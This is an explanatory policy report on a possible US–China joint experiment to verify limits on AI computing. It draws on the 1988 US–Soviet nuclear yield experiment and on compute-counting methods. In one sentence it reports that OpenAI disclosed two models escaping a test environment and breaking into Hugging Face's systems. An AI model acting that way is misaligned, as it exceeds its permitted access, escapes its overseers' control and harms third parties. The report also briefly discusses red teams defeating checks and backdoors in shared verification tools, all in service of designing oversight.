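# Prospects for a joint US–China technical experiment on AI verification

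## What a joint verification experiment is, and why one is suggested for AI

In a joint verification experiment, two states test methods of measuring each other's activity, side by side, to learn whether the methods work and whether both states can tolerate them. The term comes from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) policy now see that episode as a model for the United States and China. As of early December 2026, the two governments had not agreed on or announced an AI version.

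The idea behind a joint experiment is that the United States and China might each accept some limit on AI if each could check that the other was keeping to it. Without a check, restraint looks like handing over the lead. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

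Engineers have already invented some verification methods. But a successful test of a device in an American laboratory gives Chinese officials little evidence that it would work on Chinese chips, or that it wouldn't also copy information it was never supposed to access. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese device. Neither government is likely to rely on a method for its security without having seen it work in the other's country. A joint experiment lets both governments see this before anything depends on the result.

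### Chips, training and weights

Large AI models run on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend that do many simple calculations in parallel. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which have the power, cooling and fast internal cabling that let many chips work on one job. A single top-end server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-sized system more than $3 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that in 2026 published proposals on managing automated AI research.

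The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they compute a model from data by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a piece of software. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model without paying to train it, so the side under inspection would reject any checking method that might leak them. A limit could apply to training or inference alone, even though the same chips can do both.

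The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief, gives several reasons to check hardware rather than algorithms or data. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and share. Computing equipment is physical, and an observer can measure its operations per second, its memory, or the number of devices cabled together. Only a few companies own enough of it to matter. The brief also notes that states can restrict access to hardware, which makes it a source of conflict, and that some already control its export.

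### What verification means

Verification is checking that a statement or commitment is true without relying on the other side's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes verification tools as ones that give a party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. No method brings certainty, and how much confidence is enough is a political judgement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

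In arms control, the host is the state whose facility is being measured, and the inspecting side is the state doing the measuring. The inspecting side wants to see everything relevant, while the host wants to reveal nothing beyond that. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021), a history of cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories, describes verification as a balance between transparency and secrecy, in which each side discloses only enough for the check to work. Nuclear treaties have struck that balance with on-site inspections, data exchanges and notices of weapons movements. States also monitor each other from outside with satellites and seismometers, which arms controllers call national technical means.

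For AI, the statement under test might be quite narrow. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, offers some examples: that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training, that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The tools on offer include the following:

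- A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a data centre cable without altering it.
- Recomputation means repeating a random sample of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results.
- Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or what it is running. Its credibility rests on the chip's root of trust, a secret key and the circuitry around it.

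### What sets an experiment apart

A joint verification experiment tests whether an inspection method works, whereas a treaty inspection enforces a rule. Treaty inspectors have a legal right to look for a breach, and a breach has consequences. An experiment does not need a rule. The host can announce beforehand what its chips will be doing, and the inspecting side can see whether its instruments give the right answer. If they do not, the method has failed, but nobody has cheated. Two governments can therefore run an experiment before they have agreed on any limit, and perhaps while they still disagree about whether they want one.

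Laboratory tests are already under way, but they are one-sided. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system, with network taps, on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up whose work Amodo also describes, runs a testbed on servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips. There, a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This is a harder test than a company checking its own system, but it mainly convinces the people who own the equipment and chose the attackers. A Chinese engineer who was not involved could reasonably suspect that the red team had missed something or kept its best attack secret.

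IFP goes further and proposes a contest. Teams would each receive a small computing cluster, enter into mock agreements about how to use it, and win prizes either for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP names companies and national AI institutes, such as the American and British ones, as possible entrants. A contest among allies would be a useful rehearsal, but it would not show whether a rival would allow the same devices into its facilities.

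A verification experiment also differs from a joint safety evaluation, in which two parties test what a model can do, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon. The American and British AI safety institutes have run joint exercises of that kind. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that an evaluation uncovers new information about a system, while verification confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made about it. For example, checking a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, whereas finding out what data went into the model is evaluation. The distinction matters because a country could submit a model that passed every safety test while training another that it had not declared.

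The same paper contains perhaps the best argument for doing this work jointly. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of possible cooperation against four dangers: advancing AI capabilities in general, helping the rival in particular, exposing secrets, and giving a partner an opening for sabotage. They judged verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be less risky than evaluations or shared infrastructure. For example, learning how to prove how much computing a training run used probably does nothing to improve anyone's models. And if rivals develop a method together from an early stage, each has more reason to trust it.

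This is a reasoned judgement, not a finding from a trial, and the paper acknowledges risks. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about the installed hardware and its weaknesses. A partner could also hide a backdoor in the shared tools and later use it to fake compliance. To guard against backdoors, the paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

### The developers' request of July 2026

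Until the summer of 2026 this was mostly a subject for specialists. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that society may need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

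The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The timing helped, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

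The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories are a small share of the workforce (one early count, which Mowshowitz reprints, came to about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division), and nearly all come from these four American companies. The statement is therefore good evidence of what senior people in American AI want from their own government, but it provides no evidence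 about Chinese developers.

The text also does not mention China, verification or 1988. "Technical and governance tools" could mean many things, and the specific interpretations came from other people. Dean Ball, a signatory who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, remarked that a mechanism could begin with just the United States and China. Amodo and IFP both took the request as a call for verification technology, and IFP gave a reason that should interest people who dislike the idea of slowing down. It argued that with today's crude tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to resort to mass inspections or to shutting data centres. More precise tools would let them restrict only the most dangerous work.

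### The precedent of 1988

Researchers were drawing on nuclear history well before the statement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines how inspectors checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement and what that implies for AI. Bucknall and colleagues open their paper with the Joint Verification Experiment as an example of intense rivals working together on a shared danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the experiment to show that adversaries have developed verification together even while racing to build strategic technology.

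Amodo also cites the 1988 experiment, along with Project Vela, a programme in which the American defence research agency ARPA developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. IFP cites Vela as its model for a new US research programme. The United States could carry out Vela by itself, whereas the 1988 experiment needed Soviet consent. An AI counterpart to Vela would be a well-funded American laboratory effort. IFP does want American and Chinese officials to begin discussing which verification technologies they would use and where, but it wants those talks to guide each country's own development work, which falls short of a shared trial.

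All of this shows that rivals can cooperate on verification, but not that AI offers anything as measurable as an explosion. The technical literature has also tended to put off the question of how two countries would verify each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, lists among its limitations that it does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

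There is still a case for starting early because, as Mayhew points out, verification technology often takes longer to develop than the political will for an agreement lasts. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on a plan to place surplus weapons material under inspection without revealing secrets. American and Russian scientists did not demonstrate a prototype that would satisfy both countries' security officials until 2010, long after the will to use it had gone. Barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, by what IFP calls an optimistic measure.

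Not everyone supports such an experiment. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything resembling an arms-control deal. Mark Daley's War on the Rocks essay *When the world's at stake* (2026) raises the deeper concern that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, while each attempt to limit the exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. A trial would not remove this dilemma, but it could show how severe it is for a particular method if the host kept a careful record of what the visitors were able to learn.

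### Who could arrange one

Diplomats sort contacts between rivals into tracks. Track I means talks between governments, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track II is for private experts only. Track I talks led in September 2026 to an agreement on a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), credit it with helping to prepare the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

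Private experts could design a joint experiment, but only governments could open sensitive sites to it. China may also have few such experts. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya reports a workshop group's view that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. That may be changing. On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western scholars, including Shih and Song, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and the limits of doing so.

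Almost every practical question is still open, including what to measure in place of explosive yield and which instruments to use. The US and Chinese governments would each have to say which instruments they would allow near their best chips. Distrust, export controls or secrecy laws might also stop the equipment from reaching the other country.

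## The 1988 US–Soviet experiment: how yield was measured and what it settled

The 1988 experiment grew out of an argument over the yield of nuclear explosions, meaning the energy they release. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT or roughly ten Hiroshima bombs. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to either treaty until 1990.

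Verification does not seem to have determined the yield limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The American side raised the figure overnight because Defence Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three limits. The limit took effect only in 1976, which left both countries almost two years to test their next generation of large warheads.

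### Why Washington doubted the measurements

Seismic stations around the world easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, but measuring its size is harder. In the 1970s the United States put the accuracy of its estimates at a "factor of two", which meant that for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought that was good enough because they expected to notice a sustained programme of oversized tests and saw little military value in a single one that went unnoticed.

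The Reagan administration disagreed, and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Its officials told Congress that a Soviet test they measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. This was possible but misleading. In *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, the physicist Lamb (1988) calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion has only about a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and that the chance of this happening with two such explosions is one in 1,600. A government that wanted to cheat also could not choose the direction of the error, so its 200-kiloton test might well be measured at 250.

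The treaty contained a partial remedy that depended on ratification. Each side would then give the other the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, which would make later estimates more accurate. But several senators were unwilling to ratify the treaty because the existing estimates were not accurate enough, so the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect.

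### Seismic estimates

A seismic estimate usually starts with P waves, the first waves to reach a distant station. They travel through the body of the Earth by compressing and stretching the rock, much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds, divides it by the duration of one cycle, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The result is the magnitude. After averaging magnitudes from many stations, the seismologist converts the average into a yield with a calibration curve:

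magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. The American curve used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both places lie above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. The bias correction should remove this difference if the seismologist knows how large it is.

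American officials had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada curve gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Even so, when the treaty limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above it. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed that the figures needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the accusations of the 1980s. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the 150-kiloton limit, but by no more than random error would explain if every true yield had been within it.

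Even a single test site may need more than one correction. Seismologists studied 96 explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk range where the Soviet Union held its largest tests, with the help of the Norwegian seismic array NORSAR. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989) compared P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. The gap between the two measures differed by about 0.15 magnitude units between the north-east and the south-west of the site. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield (an illustrative figure, since the American constants were secret), an error of 0.15 turns 100 kilotons into about 160. To set the absolute scale, the seismologists had only one explosion whose yield the open literature had discussed, a 1965 blast that dug a reservoir. They estimated its yield at 111 kilotons from the size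 of its crater.

Seismologists could correct this kind of systematic error if they had known yields from the other side's test site. They can reduce random error by combining measurements from several kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. Two methods that are each good to a factor of two give a factor of 1.6 together, and three give 1.5. Lamb reported that the best seismic methods of 1988 should achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration at the Soviet site, and 1.3 with it.

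### CORRTEX

The Reagan administration wanted to measure right beside the explosion. Its preferred method was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments, which tracks the shock wave through the rock in the first few thousandths of a second. Physicists call such methods hydrodynamic, because rock under that much pressure behaves like a fluid. The measurement has five steps:

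1. Engineers drill a "satellite" hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, and slightly deeper. For yields near 150 kilotons it has to pass within about 10 metres of the bomb. They lower an electrical cable into it.
2. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds, and times their reflections.
3. When the bomb explodes, its electromagnetic pulse reaches the recorder and marks the starting time. The shock wave then hits the cable and crushes it, first near the bomb and then further and further up.
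4. The pulses now bounce back from the crushed point, so they return sooner. Analysts use the return times to calculate how much cable is left, and the layout of the two holes to work out how far the shock wave has spread.
5. The analysts fit a formula to the radius at each moment, and the formula gives the yield.

The formula rests on the cube root of the yield. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. In the same rock, an explosion with eight times the yield therefore reaches the same stage at twice the distance and after twice the time. Let s be the cube root of the yield in kilotons, R the radius in metres and t the time in milliseconds. Lamb gives the version from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory as:

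R = 6.29 × s × (t/s)^0.475

If the shock wave is 16.5 metres out after 1.2 milliseconds, for example, the yield is about 150 kilotons. Yield in this formula varies with almost the sixth power of the radius, so if the survey is wrong about the cable's position by one metre, the formula gives roughly 105 or 210 kilotons for the same explosion, depending on the direction of the error. Lamb's rule of thumb is an error of about 50 kilotons per metre. American teams therefore used special laser or gyroscopic equipment to survey both holes, hundreds of metres down.

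The formula works only during a short interval in which the shock wave spreads at much the same rate through different rocks. The evidence for that interval came mostly from silicate rocks in Nevada, and Lamb warns that the similarity does not hold for every kind of rock. Choosing the right interval also takes experience. For an American explosion in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, one choice of data gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a narrower choice gave 60. Placing the bomb at one end of a long canister can also change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, so the visitors would need the host to accept rules about how it installed its device.

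The administration predicted in 1986, based on four trials in Nevada, that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. At the 150-kiloton limit, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of about 115 to 195 kilotons, compared with 75 to 300 for a factor of two. Even with the narrower range, an explosion exactly at the limit would still be measured as above it about half the time.

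Administration officials called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Lamb objected that CORRTEX and seismometers both infer the yield from the motion of rock, one from a few metres away and the other from thousands of kilometres. The more important difference is that CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill next to the bomb, so it cannot measure a secret test. Seismometers can run permanently and from far away. A third option is to analyse the radioactive debris, but treaty negotiators have usually left it aside because it can reveal how the bomb was designed.

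### The unofficial monitoring of 1986–88

Part of the case against seismology was that Americans had too little data from inside the Soviet Union. An American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk could have provided some. The US government proposed the station in 1979, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. But by then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the US government decided that its new controls on technology transfer ruled out sending the equipment.

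Private scientists were working near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan before the two governments began their experiment. Under a May 1986 agreement, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up three temporary seismic stations around the site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing and was urging the United States to do the same. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan, even as a Pentagon official complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields.

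The NRDC also recruited university seismologists for joint experiments with conventional explosives in both countries. The Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* lists a blast of ten tons of TNT in Nevada on 29 April 1988. The seismologists concluded that they could detect explosions from hundreds of miles away, tell them apart from earthquakes and estimate their size. The experiments gave useful evidence about how well the ground carries signals, but weaker evidence about yields near the treaty limit of 150 kilotons, which is 15,000 times the size of the Nevada blast.

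The political effect may have mattered more. Once Moscow had shown that it would accept American instruments near its test site, IRIS, a consortium of American universities, negotiated a larger programme with the Soviet Academy. The programme began in April 1988 with the US Geological Survey as a partner. The plan was for about 20 stations on Soviet territory and a comparable number in the United States that would send data to the Soviet side.

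### How the two governments designed the experiment

Government scientists from the two countries met in Geneva in July 1986 to compare their preferred methods. The Soviets favoured seismology and objected that a cable so close to a bomb would allow spying. In September 1987 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed on the idea of an experiment but not on the method. Formal negotiations followed late that year, and specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories took part alongside the diplomats.

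The US and Soviet governments broke the deadlock by allowing both methods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* describes the agreement they signed at the Washington summit in December 1987. Each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and methods that proved accurate would become part of the treaties' verification rules. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988.

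By then the teams had already moved in, with 33 Soviet scientists in Nevada and 34 American technicians at the Soviet site in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* recounts that American military transport planes landing at Semipalatinsk so alarmed the local people that one reportedly asked, "Is this war?" The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig so that the hole would meet American specifications.

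On 28 June the two sides exchanged data on five past tests each, including yields and geology, along with core samples of rock. "We have never seen Soviet yields before," said Troy Wade, the acting head of defence programmes at the US Department of Energy, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Even before either joint explosion, the exchange supplied the calibration that seismologists had wanted since 1974.

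At each explosion, both sides tried hydrodynamic and long-distance seismic measurement. The Soviet Union had its own hydrodynamic techniques, including one in which the shock wave destroys a series of switches. The NRDC's seismologists also planned to record the Nevada explosion from their stations in Nevada and California.

The hosts had two ways to protect their secrets. The first was to choose what to explode and where to measure it. The manager of the Nevada site said that its explosion had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, so the visitors were not watching an ordinary weapons experiment. Using a satellite hole also kept the measuring cable out of the shaft that held the bomb and its diagnostic equipment. In Nevada, however, the Americans put CORRTEX cables in both holes.

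The other protection was strict physical control, which the two governments had written into a 105-page agreement. In Nevada, an orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. A second fence enclosed the cables between the Soviet instruments and the bomb, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. Soviet visitors lived in Mercury, a government settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site* reported that during one ordinary American test that year, officials kept seven of them there, about 40 miles from the explosion, and did not let them monitor it.

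Each side could also search the other's belongings without restriction. On 17 July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock from the test site in crates that three Americans had packed. The Soviet government expressed concern, the US government called the incident a misunderstanding, and the three Americans did not return. The experiment still went ahead. The Nevada test cost $25 million, within the normal range for an American nuclear test.

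### What the instruments showed

The first explosion took place 2,020 feet underground in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to figures in the Washington Post, which van der Vink and Paine repeat, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, probably one for each hole. Taken literally, these readings from the method Washington preferred meant that the United States had broken the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments far from the site had measured 140 kilotons, exactly the yield the Americans had planned.

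American officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit, and the readings are consistent with that. If the explosion really was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX overestimated it by 11% to 16%, well within a factor of 1.3. The result illustrates how an accurate instrument can register a false violation when a state tests close to the limit. One explosion is not enough to rank two methods whose error ranges overlap this much, so the result does not show that seismology is better. The Soviet seismologists had also received the yields of five earlier American tests seven weeks before, an advantage the Americans of the 1970s had lacked.

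The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. An independent seismic estimate put its yield at 113 kilotons. If that estimate was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the true yield was between about 87 and 147 kilotons, all within the limit.

The US government refused to release the official yield of the Soviet test or the yields of the five earlier Soviet explosions. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, reportedly said in July 1989 that his side had suggested publishing the results and that the Americans had refused. The American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had never agreed on a release. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union collapsed. The planners of an AI trial could avoid such a dispute by agreeing beforehand on what to publish.

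### The argument over what it proved

On the morning of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). On 14 September, the day of the Soviet explosion, it announced in a second statement that the two tests had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). That left little time for a careful analysis, but the claim about nonintrusiveness has some support. Soviet officials had feared that the cable would reveal secrets, and they accepted it in the treaty after seeing it in use.

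Many seismologists drew the opposite lesson, that remote methods had been adequate all along. Their best evidence came from outside the experiment. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions, and a seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of them. Estimates from those recordings all agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX. The sample was small and the Soviets had supplied the yields themselves, but Congress's technical advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1988. Administration officials who called their study flawed never supplied technical evidence against it.

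Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the whole dispute was a delaying tactic. On their account, opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it could never verify one and because time spent on it delayed negotiations on a ban. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, describing this reasoning among officials. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since they worked for IRIS and the NRDC respectively, and both organisations ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Gaffney's testimony is hard to dismiss, though, because he opposed a test ban. Some Soviet motives may have been political too. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had gone along partly to avoid offending Washington while the two were negotiating cuts in strategic and conventional forces.

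Many participants valued the contact between scientists more than the accuracy of the cable. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the most important result was getting to know American nuclear physicists. Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, also valued the trust that the teams built by working step by step. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes both men. Participants tend to remember such projects fondly, but later events support their view. The two countries' weapons laboratories went on to work together for more than two decades, on projects involving thousands of scientists. The contacts ended after political relations broke down. As Mayhew recounts, Russia suspended the main agreement on nuclear research in 2016, under pressure from American sanctions.

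### From the experiment to ratification

After the second explosion the negotiators returned to Geneva, and by 1990 they had new verification protocols for both treaties. The protocols included both methods of measuring yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurement for weapon tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection for those above 35. The two sides would also share the boundaries and geology of their test sites to help interpret the seismic data.

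The protocol had to define what counts as one test. Its text, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, treats two or more explosions as a single test if they occur within a circle two kilometres wide and within a tenth of a second. This mattered in practice because in June 1988, while the Soviet scientists were in Nevada, the United States had set off two bombs at once in the same shaft.

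The United States softened its accusations as the negotiations ended. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped "likely" violations from its report to Congress and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. On 25 September the Senate consented unanimously to both treaties, and they entered into force on 11 December.

It is difficult to say how much of this the experiment caused. Relations between the two countries were improving quickly for other reasons, and the treaties had lost much of their military importance. More accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads, and designers had become better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from smaller tests. These low stakes may have made it easier for each country to let in the other's engineers. The experiment did remove the objection that had held up ratification, by showing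 that each country could measure explosions on the other's territory without an unacceptable loss of secrets. But the Soviet Union never had to host such measurements under the treaty, because it had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

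## What an AI experiment would measure in place of explosive yield

In 1988 the scientists at each test site had to measure one quantity, the explosion's yield in kilotons. AI has no such obvious quantity to measure. The planners of an AI experiment would have to choose a claim about some chips or a model, and then test whether visitors could check it.

The 1988 trial also had six advantages that an AI experiment may lack. It supported a limit the two sides had already signed, measured a single physical quantity, and used methods that had already worked at home. The two sides gave each other equal access, controlled what the visitors could learn, and had two independent measurements to compare.

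### How far the comparison with 1988 holds

The biggest difference is that the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI development. By 1988 the 150-kiloton limit was 14 years old, and the United States and the Soviet Union had discussed how strictly to interpret it. Edward Ifft, the deputy to the chief American negotiator in 1974, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation.

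The nearest equivalents for AI are much vaguer. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits alongside the channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a kind of rule, but measuring a data centre would not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

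The other serious difference is that computing leaves no signal comparable to an explosion's. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. A data centre draws power and gives off heat, but according to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can detect this reliably only above about 10 megawatts, the power used by some 10,000 H100 chips. That figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Satellite images of a large data centre also do not show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

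AI verification methods have also been tested less at home than CORRTEX, which the Americans had tried in Nevada before they took it to Kazakhstan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Money and time could fix this, and the pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing are a start.

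In principle, reciprocity is easy to arrange with one rack of chips in each country, but the racks would probably differ. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few while the country developed its own. A method that worked on Nvidia chips in America might fail on Huawei chips in China. The two countries also have different numbers of chips. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counted worldwide, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Visiting a site of a given size would therefore probably expose a larger share of China's computing than of America's.

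Limiting what the visitors learn may be easier than in 1988. The host could train a throwaway model on public text, so a leak of its weights would do no harm. But such a trial would provide little evidence about leaks from a working data centre. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor there could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

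The comparison with nuclear testing holds best for independent measurements. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Any two of the three technical methods could serve as the independent measurements, as the cable and the seismometer did for nuclear tests. Even the people who set off those tests could not measure the yield precisely, but in an AI experiment the two governments could agree beforehand on exactly what a small training run would compute, then check their instruments against it.

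### Counting the computing in a training run

The closest thing to yield is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. Researchers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model they use an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

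Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 operations, or 1.2 × 10^20. If the host used eight chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, the run would take 37,500 seconds. That is a little over ten hours, so visitors could watch all of it in a day.

An inspector who knew only the total number of operations could not tell whether the chips had trained a model or served one. Running a finished model takes only the two operations per parameter for each token, so the same model would also use 1.2 × 10^20 operations to process 60 billion tokens for customers.

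The 6ND formula also works poorly for some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. The formula leaves out the computation used to generate those attempts, so the two sides would have to agree on how to count it.

### Limits that researchers have proposed

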